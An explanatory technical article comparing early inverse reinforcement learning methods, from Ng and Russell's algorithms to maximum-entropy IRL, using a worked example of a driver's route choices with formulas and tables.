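# MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning compared with the methods before it, 2000–2008

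## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what did Ng and Russell leave unsolved?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, a numerical score for how well things are going, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that score. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), gives the example of driving, where the programmer would have to decide how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. IRL infers those values from recordings of people driving.

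Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in control theory in 1964, according to the history in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Four more methods followed by 2008: apprenticeship learning from Pieter Abbeel and Ng in 2004, maximum margin planning from Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich in 2006, Bayesian IRL from Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, and maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) IRL from Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Bagnell and Anind Dey in 2008. All five methods learn from a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed. Demonstrators make mistakes, and the methods differ considerably in how they handle them. Ng and Russell largely set mistakes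 aside and assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally.

### States, policies and rewards

All five methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. For a driver, the states might be road junctions and the actions the available turns. The probabilities matter when an action can fail to have its intended effect, as when a robot's wheels slip. In Ng and Russell's version, the reward R(s) depends only on the state s, which simplifies the algebra.

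A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value V(s) is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

V(s) = the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s

If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Behaviour is suboptimal if it earns less than the maximum reward possible under the demonstrator's own reward function. A driver who dislikes highways and avoids them is therefore not making a mistake, even if the trip is slower.

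An IRL algorithm receives the whole MDP except the reward, together with the demonstrator's policy or a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour. Some people want the reward itself. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention researchers on animal and human behaviour, for whom the reward describes what the agent is trying to achieve. Others want a machine that behaves as the demonstrator does, and for them the reward is only a means. Imitation can succeed without recovering the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". Ng and Russell wanted the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable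 definition of the task". For example, a driver's preference for short trips and safe roads still applies in a new town, where a list of turns learned in the old one would be useless.

With many states, a separate reward for each is too much to learn. The usual simplification makes the reward a weighted sum of features φ, which are measurable properties of a state such as the number of highway miles it covers:

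R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

The algorithm then has to find only the d weights. The feature expectations of a policy or a set of demonstrations are the average totals of these features that it accumulates, discounted if the MDP uses discounting. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever the weights are, and most of the later methods rely on this.

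### When is a known policy optimal?

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many states and the observer knows both the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's complete policy. Write a1 for the action that the policy picks in each state (the label can stand for a different physical action in different states). Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for action a, with the chance of going from state i to state j in row i and column j. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

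(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

The condition is easier to read from the right. The values of the demonstrator's policy satisfy V = R + γP_a1V, which is the reward in the current state plus the discounted expected value of the next state under a1. Solving for V gives (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, so that block is the list of values under the policy. Multiplying it by P_a1 gives the expected value of the next state after taking a1, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same for a. The first must be at least as large as the second in every state. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from the standard test of optimality, that no single departure from the policy can increase the expected return. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

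For example, suppose there are two states, A and B. One action always leads to B, the other always leads to A, and the demonstrator always heads for B. The matrix condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A), which is all we can infer from the behaviour. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, but so do 99 and 100, or 0 and 0.

The all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour in any MDP because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it makes all actions optimal in all states. Martin, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists other ways to change a reward without changing the behaviour it explains, such as adding the same constant to every state's reward or multiplying the whole reward by five. Another way is shaping, which applies when the reward may also depend on the next state. Shaping assigns any number B(s) to each state and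 adds B(s) − γB(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum along a path, the added terms cancel until only B of the starting state is left, and no choice of action can change that.

Ng and Russell considered requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one. This excludes the zero reward but, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still admits rewards arbitrarily close to zero. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this "degeneracy" as a key issue for all three of the paper's algorithms. Researchers later called the problem partial identifiability, meaning that the data narrow down the reward without determining it. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers have commonly responded by adding assumptions until only one reward is left.

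### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell also assumed that a good reward should clearly separate the demonstrator's action, a1, from the alternatives. Their algorithm calculates the gap in value between a1 and the next-best action in each state. It then picks the reward with the largest sum of gaps over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and its absolute value in any state cannot exceed a fixed limit Rmax, because otherwise scaling up the rewards could widen the gaps forever. The objective and constraints can all be written in linear form, so the problem can be solved with a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation.

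In the two-state case the gap is R(B) − R(A) in both states, and the program maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

For any λ below 2, the best choice is R(B) = Rmax and R(A) = −Rmax. For any λ above 2, it is zero for both. Vaidyanath describes the same jump in the general case and considers a λ just below the threshold the best setting. The answer is now unique, but not because of the demonstrator's behaviour. An agent indifferent to A would have behaved the same way, and the program would still assign A a negative reward as large as B's positive one. Preferring wide gaps is a reasonable heuristic for choosing among rewards, but it is not evidence about the demonstrator.

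For very large or infinite state spaces, Ng and Russell switched to rewards that are weighted sums of features and checked the condition only at a sample of states. Because such a reward may not satisfy every inequality, they allowed violations but penalized them, counting each one double.

Their remaining algorithm drops the assumption that anyone knows the whole policy. It needs only trajectories, which are recorded runs of behaviour, and a simulator in which to try out other policies:

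1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the recorded runs, and start a list of rival policies with one chosen at random.
2. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, under which the demonstrator outscores the rivals by the largest total. Where a rival comes out ahead, count the shortfall twice.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and add it to the rivals.
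4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the reward looks satisfactory.

The stopping rule is loose, but this version is the closest to practice, where an observer has recorded trips but no access to the driver's policy. Abbeel and Ng's work uses the same loop of guessing a reward, solving for the best behaviour and comparing that behaviour with the demonstrations.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems with known rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by Shaz-5, describes three set-ups and reports on new runs of each.

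One experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. Only one square has a reward. With 25 states and three alternatives to each chosen action, the optimality condition gives 75 inequalities on 25 unknown rewards. Alexander illustrates how the estimated reward became simpler as λ grew in the original experiments. In Shaz-5's runs, the estimated reward came close to the true one.

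In the mountain-car task, a car must reach the top of a hill, and the state is the car's continuous position and velocity. The true reward is −1 per step until the car gets there. The algorithm could only use rewards that were weighted sums of 26 bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions of the car's position, and Shaz-5 found that this was enough to capture the structure of the true reward. The last problem replaces the grid with a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each move covers 0.2 in the intended direction plus noise, and the true reward is 1 in the corner square from 0.8 to 1 on both axes and 0 elsewhere. The trajectory-based algorithm gave what Shaz-5 calls "reasonable solutions" to this problem.

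These are fair tests of whether the heuristics pick a sensible reward when the demonstrator behaves optimally, but they don't test what happens when the demonstrator errs. The 30% of random moves in the grid come from the environment and are included in the transition probabilities given to the algorithm. The agent still chooses the best action every time.

### Ten trips to work

A driver who varies their route to work is an example of a less consistent demonstrator. Three routes of equal length join the driver's home and workplace. Route H is all highway, route M is half highway and half local roads, and route L is all local roads. In ten trips the driver takes H seven times, L three times and M never.

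Assume each route has length 1 and there is no discounting. The features are highway distance and local distance, with weights w_h and w_l, so H earns w_h, L earns w_l, and M earns the average of the two. The seven trips on H are optimal only if w_h is at least as large as w_l, and the three trips on L are optimal only if w_l is at least as large as w_h. The weights must therefore be equal, which means all three routes earn the same. This reward fits all ten trips, but it would fit any other ten trips just as well. It doesn't capture the driver's evident preference for highways or explain why M never appears.

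Ng and Russell's trajectory-based algorithm has the same problem. The driver's feature expectations are 0.7 highway and 0.3 local, and a policy that picks routes at random averages 0.5 of each. Let d be w_h minus w_l. The driver outscores the random policy by 0.2d, so the first round maximises d by setting w_h = 1 and w_l = −1, which is a sensible reading of the driver. But the best policy for those weights takes H every time and outscores the driver by 0.3d. When the algorithm adds this policy to the comparison, it counts the shortfall twice, and the total becomes 0.2d − 0.6d, or −0.4d. Negative values of d also give a total below zero, so the program chooses d = 0 and loses the preference for highways. If the solver then breaks the three-way tie by returning L, the next round favours highways again, and the round after that goes back to d = 0.

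According to Vaidyanath's summary, Ng and Russell proposed future work that included handling noise in how agents select actions. For behaviour far from optimal, they hoped to find rewards that are consistent only within particular regions of the state space.

The later methods inherited two separate problems. Too many rewards fit optimal behaviour, and there may be no informative reward that fits imperfect behaviour. Researchers are still working on both. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the ambiguity between rewards, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for the rewards compatible with several suboptimal demonstrators. Imperfect behaviour was the more pressing problem for Ziebart and colleagues because they wanted to learn from real driving data, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement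 Learning* describes as "inherently noisy and imperfect".

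## How did apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning treat imperfect demonstrators?

Neither method requires a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning searches for behaviour that achieves as much reward as the demonstrator's did, mistakes included. Maximum margin planning searches for a reward whose best path resembles the demonstrated one, and it allows some mismatch with a penalty.

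### Why matching the averages is enough

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, "without necessarily succeeding". Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ(π) for those of a policy π. Suppose an algorithm finds a policy for which these two lists of numbers are within a distance ε of each other. Then, for the demonstrator's true weights w*, whatever they are,

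|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The left side is the difference in value between the policy and the demonstrator. The first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds because a weighted sum of differences cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector. The second relies on the assumption that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which means the length of w* is also at most 1. Some limit is necessary because multiplying the reward by a thousand would multiply the gap by a thousand.

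This argument doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, so the guarantee covers people who make mistakes. But the learner is only guaranteed as much reward as the demonstrator earned, which may be less than the demonstrator wanted. Suppose the driver in the ten-trip example really prefers highways, and let d be the highway weight minus the local weight. The driver averages 0.7 highway and 0.3 local, so the driver and any learner that matches those averages earn 0.3d less per trip than they would by taking H every time.

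### The loop

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng kept the loop from Ng and Russell's paper, which starts with a random policy and adds the best policy for each new guess at the weights. Ng and Russell chose the weights by adding up the demonstrator's margins over all rival policies. Abbeel and Ng instead chose the weights, with length at most 1, that give the largest margin t over the closest rival, and they changed the loop to stop once t is no larger than ε.

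Picking the weights this way is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two sets of points with the widest possible gap. One set holds the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the other holds those of the learned policies. Once the gap has shrunk to ε, some weighted average of the policies' feature expectations is within ε of the demonstrator's.

The loop returns the whole list of policies, and Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to use it. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one. At least one is guaranteed to perform no more than ε worse than the demonstrator, and with k features the designer never has to examine more than k + 1 policies. Alternatively, a further optimisation finds the mixture of policies whose feature averages are closest to the demonstrator's. The agent then picks one policy from the mixture at random at the start of each run and follows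 it to the end.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop finishes. The number of iterations is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

An observer only has a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour, so they also calculated how many demonstrations m are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(2k/δ)

Neither bound depends on the number of states, which matters for large problems, but both are pessimistic. With 64 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, the second formula gives a bound of about 100,000 demonstrations.

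### A large grid and five ways to drive

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. One used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16, with one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of a positive reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler ones that copy actions directly. One repeated whatever the expert had done in a square and moved at random in squares the expert had never visited. The other two used the expert's action frequencies, or most common action, in each region. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. The two region-based methods never reached it, because a single rule for a whole region is too crude. But the expert followed an optimal policy, so the experiment didn't test how the algorithm handles an expert's errors.

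In the driving simulator, the demonstrator was one of the authors. The car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could take any of three lanes or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its position and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The author drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

- "Nice" avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right.
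- "Nasty" hit as many cars as possible.
- "Right lane nice" stayed in the right lane but left the road to avoid cars.
- "Right lane nasty" drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane.
- "Middle lane" stayed in the middle and ignored all other cars.

After 30 iterations per style, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection, and in all five cases it visibly reproduced the style. The weights mostly made sense too. For example, collisions got a negative weight for the nice driver and a positive one for the nasty driver. The averages matched less closely, as we might expect from a policy picked by eye. The nasty demonstrator, for instance, spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the chosen policy spent 32%.

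The nasty driver hit cars on purpose, so those collisions don't count as mistakes here. The person at the controls probably made some real mistakes too, but they couldn't be counted because there was no true reward to measure them against.

### Many mixtures fit the same driver

The ten-trip driver averages 0.7 highway and 0.3 local, and no single route has those proportions, so matching them requires a random mixture of routes. Two mixtures that match are 70% H and 30% L, and 50% H, 40% M and 10% L. In general, M can have any share m from 0 to 60%, provided H gets 0.7 − m/2 and L gets 0.3 − m/2. These mixtures differ greatly as predictions of the driver's choices, but they all have the same expected reward under every linear reward function, so the performance guarantee applies equally to all of them.

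Ziebart and colleagues raised this objection in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writing that "No method is proposed to resolve the ambiguity." Read literally, that is too strong, since Abbeel and Ng's procedure does end with one mixture or one hand-picked policy. But nothing in the procedure favors that answer over another that matches equally well. If the random first policy is M, the loop adds H and stops, and the closest mixture is 40% H and 60% M. If the first policy is H or L, the loop adds the other one and returns 70% H and 30% L. The same ten trips therefore lead to opposite ends of the range, depending on the first policy.

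The 40–60 mixture describes this driver badly because it puts most of the probability on a route the driver never took and none on L, which the driver took three times. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues raise the problem of zero probabilities in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, where they note that their own model always gives the observed behaviour some probability. Choosing a policy by hand doesn't help with prediction either. A designer who believes the driver likes highways would choose H, which is a sensible choice for a robot but doesn't account for the three trips on L.

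Later accounts agree about the ambiguity. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, describe the 2004 method as finding one of infinitely many randomised policies, which "can differ wildly in the behavior they actually manifest". Abbeel himself co-wrote a survey with Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), which calls feature matching ambiguous and in need of further conditions. The ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to build a machine that performs as well as the demonstrator, but it matters if the goal is to predict what a person will do next.

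### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, avoided mixtures by looking for a reward under which a planner's single best path is close to the demonstrated one. Bagnell later co-wrote the MaxEnt paper, which criticizes this method.

Suppose there are n demonstrations. Let f(y) be the feature totals of a path y, and let y_i be the i-th demonstrated path. The loss L_i(y) measures how far y departs from y_i, for example by counting the states on y that the demonstrator didn't visit. Leaving aside an adjustment for paths of different lengths, the method chooses weights w and slack variables ζ_i that minimise

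(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ζ_i^q

while satisfying, for every demonstration i and every possible path y,

w·f(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ w·f(y) + L_i(y)

The constraint requires the demonstrated path to outscore each alternative by a margin equal to that alternative's loss. The margin is small for a path that differs by one street and large for one on the other side of town. The slack ζ_i is the amount by which a demonstration falls short of this requirement, and q is 1 if the penalty for falling short is linear or 2 if it is squared. The term with λ keeps the weights small, for the same reason that Ng and Russell capped the rewards at Rmax. The all-zero reward, which was a problem for Ng and Russell, is now penalized because it produces no margin and needs slack equal to the largest loss.

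There may be an enormous number of alternative paths, but if the constraint holds for the path with the highest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. An ordinary planner can find that path. Ratliff and colleagues used this in a subgradient method, which is a version of gradient descent for functions with sharp corners:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. For each demonstration, add the loss to the reward and have the planner find the best path. The added loss makes bad paths look better than they are, so the demonstrated path has to win with a handicap.
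3. Compare the feature totals of the two paths. Raise the weights of features that the demonstrated path has more of, and lower the weights of features that the planned path has more of.
4. Shrink all the weights slightly, as the λ term requires, and go back to step 2.

The weights converge to the best solution if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and quickly get close to it if the step size is small and fixed. The demonstrations can come from different maps, with different starts and destinations, as long as the features are the same.

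### Roads and trees from above

Ratliff and colleagues tested maximum margin planning on route planning for outdoor robots. They divided overhead maps into cells and used A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, as the planner. In the first experiment, the features came from a single colour satellite image. One example path that kept to the road taught the planner to follow roads in another part of the map. A different example on the same terrain taught it to stay hidden among trees.

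The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter. On terrain held out of training, the planned path often matched the one a teacher had drawn, and where it didn't, it still favoured roads over grass and avoided buildings. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. It was typically right 70–85% of the time, but its paths were poor because small errors add up over a long route. For another comparison, they learned costs from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand as low, medium or high cost. Although the labels gave the learner much more information, its paths were still significantly worse.

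These results are encouraging for teaching a robot to plan, but they don't measure how the method performs as demonstrations get worse, because Ratliff and colleagues did not vary the quality of the demonstrations.

### What happens to the driver's error rate?

The ten trips show how slack handles inconsistent behaviour. This example uses linear slack (q = 1), omits the λ term, and defines the loss as the share of miles on the wrong road type. If the driver took H, the loss is 0 for H, 0.5 for M and 1 for L. If the driver took L, the loss is 1 for H, 0.5 for M and 0 for L.

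With d again as the highway advantage, each trip on H needs slack of 1 − d, or none if d is at least 1. Each trip on L needs slack of 1 + d, or none if d is −1 or lower. For d between −1 and 1, the total is

7(1 − d) + 3(1 + d) = 10 − 4d

This total falls until d reaches 1. After that, the seven trips on H need no slack, but the three on L need more as d grows, so the total rises. The best highway advantage is therefore exactly 1. This is better than the result of Ng and Russell's loop, which lost the preference for highways.

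| Trips on H and L | Total slack for d between −1 and 1 | Best d | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 10 − 2d | 1 | H |
| 7 and 3 | 10 − 4d | 1 | H |
| 9 and 1 | 10 − 8d | 1 | H |

The method learns the same reward from a driver who takes the local road on four trips in ten as from one who takes it on one trip in ten. The two cases differ only in the leftover slack, which the planner never uses. With squared slack, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments, the best highway advantage d is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three drivers. But the planner still returns H every time, and the method has no rule for turning an advantage of 0.4 into a probability of taking L.

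### The objection and the defence

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes "significant drawbacks" that arise when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues expected this to happen often, either because people are imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something they care about. The ten trips are such a case because no reward can make H and L each clearly better than the other.

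Ratliff and colleagues had already allowed for imperfect demonstrators. Slack variables let their algorithm violate constraints it could not satisfy, and they got somewhat better results by smoothing the loss so that nearby paths counted as nearly correct. They aimed to mimic behaviour directly and took no position on whether the demonstrator was maximising any reward. They thought feature matching made the stronger assumption, because a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features must do about as well as the demonstrator under every linear reward.

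This is a good defence for a robot that needs one route, because always predicting H is right on 70% of the driver's trips, while drawing at random from the 70–30 mixture is right on only 58%. The defence is weaker if the aim is to model the driver, because a single predicted path doesn't show how often the driver will choose another. Osa and colleagues similarly say that the margin approach works well when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and that otherwise a distribution over behaviours may be preferable.

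*Learning to Search*, a later paper from the maximum margin planning group, reports that slack wasn't always enough, because many human demonstrations are suboptimal enough to harm what the method learns. For example, a person may swing wide around an obstacle on a uniform field of grass. A shorter path across the same grass has a lower total cost whenever grass has a positive cost, so no cost function can make the wide path the best one. The algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass anyway, which can spoil what it has learned from people who avoided grass.

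Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, compare the damage to that of mislabelled examples in ordinary classification. They describe two remedies developed for an off-road vehicle called Crusher. The first gives the demonstrated and planned paths equal total weight in each update, so extra length alone no longer pushes costs down. In their example, this raised the learned cost of grass by about 12%. The second treats a demonstration as a corridor and trains on the cheapest path inside it. This tripled the learned cost of trees by smoothing out paths that passed slightly too close to them. The algorithm can then get stuck in a local optimum, although Silver and colleagues found that using several demonstrations avoided this in practice. Neither remedy would help with the ten trips, because H and L are equally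 long and no narrow corridor around L contains H.

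## What did MaxEnt add to Bayesian IRL's model of error?

MaxEnt IRL models error by comparing whole paths, whereas Bayesian IRL compares the actions available at each junction. MaxEnt kept Bayesian IRL's 2007 assumption that demonstrators make mistakes, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Comparing whole paths makes the reward easier to fit, and a path no longer loses probability just because it passes through more junctions.

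Bayesian IRL and MaxEnt both use an exponential choice model, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. Bayesian IRL divides probability among the actions at each state separately (an action-level model), while MaxEnt divides it among whole paths (a path-level model).

### Bayesian IRL's fallible demonstrator

Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward a demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator picks a with probability

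P(a | s) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number α expresses the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the worse one has a probability of 27% when α is 1 and 0.7% when α is 5.

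Doubling α has the same effect as doubling every reward. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a demonstrator is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones, and has to fix either α or the scale of the rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator isn't exploring and follows a policy that stays the same over time. The probability of all the observed actions is then the product of their separate probabilities. Bayes' theorem combines this likelihood with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward function R was before anyone saw the demonstrator act:

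P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

Bayesian IRL produces a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions. It weights every reward function by its plausibility, whereas Ng and Russell picked one of the many that fit. The prior can be uniform if the observer has no opinion about the rewards, or Laplacian, with a sharp peak at zero, if most states probably have little reward. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it did significantly better than priors without such links.

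One of their theorems, which the paper states without proof, connects the two methods. If the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the full policy, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. The logarithm of that prior penalizes the sum of absolute rewards, as Ng and Russell's λ term does.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior's mean rather than its highest point, because the posterior typically has several peaks. No simple formula gives the mean, so their PolicyWalk algorithm estimates it by sampling. It takes small random steps through the space of reward functions and accepts or rejects each step so that it visits more probable rewards more often. It also keeps the current optimal policy and updates it when a step makes another action better. Even so, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse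 Reinforcement Learning* that the original method may have to solve a whole planning problem at every step, possibly thousands of times.

The tests used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One agent learned by trial and error, with a learning rate that let it come close to the best policy without reaching it. The other maximised reward but looked slightly too few steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. Neither agent's errors followed the exponential rule, so the method seems to tolerate some mismatch between its model and the demonstrator, although the comparison was with an algorithm that assumes no errors.

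### The least committed distribution

MaxEnt starts from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which many mixtures of routes satisfy in the ten-trip example. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

entropy = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

The sum runs over all paths y. The mixture of 70% H and 30% L has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the mixture of 40% H and 60% M has 0.97. The highest entropy any matching mixture can have is 1.41 bits. A mixture with less entropy gives some paths more probability than the averages justify.

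The workshop version of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the problem in one line: maximise the entropy subject to matching the feature counts. The standard way to solve it is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let f(y) be the feature totals of path y and f̄ the demonstrator's averages. The multipliers θ enforce the matching, and μ makes the probabilities sum to 1:

−Σ P(y) log P(y) + θ·(Σ P(y) f(y) − f̄) + μ(Σ P(y) − 1)

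At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero:

−log P(y) − 1 + θ·f(y) + μ = 0

Solving for P(y) gives

P(y) = exp(θ·f(y)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(y)) over all paths. The multipliers play the role of the reward weights w in the earlier methods, so θ·f(y) is the reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and better paths are exponentially more likely. Ramachandran and Amir assumed an exponential rule because it was easy to reason with. In MaxEnt it follows from matching the averages and assuming nothing else.

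For the ten trips, the solution is 55.4% H, 29.2% M and 15.4% L, with a highway advantage of 1.28. Unlike maximum margin planning, MaxEnt learns a different advantage when the driver takes L more or less often:

| Trips on H and L | Highway advantage | H | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.61 | 43.8% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| 7 and 3 | 1.28 | 55.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% |
| 9 and 1 | 3.45 | 82.6% | 14.7% | 2.6% |

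The trips on L are no longer leftover slack. Their frequency now measures how strongly the driver prefers highways.

The prediction for M is poor, since the driver never took it. MaxEnt matches only the averages, and M's reward is always halfway between H's and L's, so its probability must lie between theirs. A feature that counts changes of road type would let the model learn that this driver avoids M. But with no trips on M, the fitted penalty would grow without limit unless something restrained it, as the λ term does in maximum margin planning.

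### Fitting the weights

The maximum-entropy weights are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is θ·f̄ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f̄ − Σ P(y) f(y)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature averages minus the averages expected under the model. If all the weights start at zero, the three routes are equally likely and the expected highway average is 0.5. The driver's average is 0.7, so the first update raises the highway weight and lowers the local one. The updates stop when the observed and expected averages match, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee then applies.

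Listing every path is impossible on a real map, because their number grows exponentially with length. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that avoids the list. When actions have certain outcomes, it works like this:

1. In the backward pass, start with Z = 1 at the ends of the paths and work back towards the start. The Z of an action is the exponential of the current state's reward times the Z of the state it leads to. The Z of a state is the sum over its actions.
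2. Divide the Z of each action by the Z of its state to get the action's probability.
3. In the forward pass, put all the probability on the starting state and move it along step by step according to those action probabilities.
4. Add up the expected visits to each state and multiply by the state's features. This gives the expected averages that the gradient needs.

When each action has only one possible outcome, fitting MaxEnt is a convex problem, because the log-likelihood subtracts a convex term, log Z(θ), from one that is linear in the weights, θ·f̄. Gradient steps therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In the action-level model, Q* replaces the linear term. Q* is a maximum over many policies, so the log-likelihood can have several peaks. In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues named this as a main weakness of the action-level model, along with its lack of a performance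 guarantee.

### When choices come in sequence

None of this changes the likelihood for the ten trips. The driver makes only one choice, at home, so the Q* of each route is its reward. With α = 1, Bayesian IRL therefore assigns the trips the same probability as MaxEnt for any weights. Under a uniform prior whose range includes 1.28, its most probable highway advantage is also 1.28.

Bayesian IRL even retains more information here, because its posterior gives the uncertainty about the advantage, while MaxEnt returns only the best-fitting value. The ten trips are only about 3.5 times as probable with an advantage of 1.28 as with no preference, and about 5 times as probable as with an advantage of 3. Bajgar and colleagues point out that Bayesian IRL works with other models of the demonstrator, including MaxEnt's distribution over paths, so an observer can use that distribution and still get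 a posterior.

The two models differ when a path involves more than one choice. In an example from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, three paths lead from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share a first action and then split at a junction, while path 3 leaves A separately. Suppose all three have a reward of 0. MaxEnt's backward pass gives the junction a Z of 2, one for each path beyond it. The shared action therefore gets two thirds of the probability at A, and each path has a probability of one third.

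The action-level model looks only at the best path beyond each action. The two actions at A are equally good by that measure, so each gets 50%. Paths 1 and 2 then have to split their half:

| Rewards of paths 1, 2 and 3 | Model | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | MaxEnt | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0, 0, 0 | Action-level, α = 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0, −0.1, −0.1 | MaxEnt | 35.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
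| 0, −0.1, −0.1 | Action-level, α = 1 | 27.6% | 24.9% | 47.5% |

In the last row, path 3 is the most likely even though path 1 is better. This distortion, called label bias, occurs because an action-level model gives less probability to paths that pass through more branching points. The probabilities can also depend on the direction of travel. If the three roads meet only at B, a driver going back to A chooses among all three at once, and with equal rewards the action-level model gives each a probability of one third.

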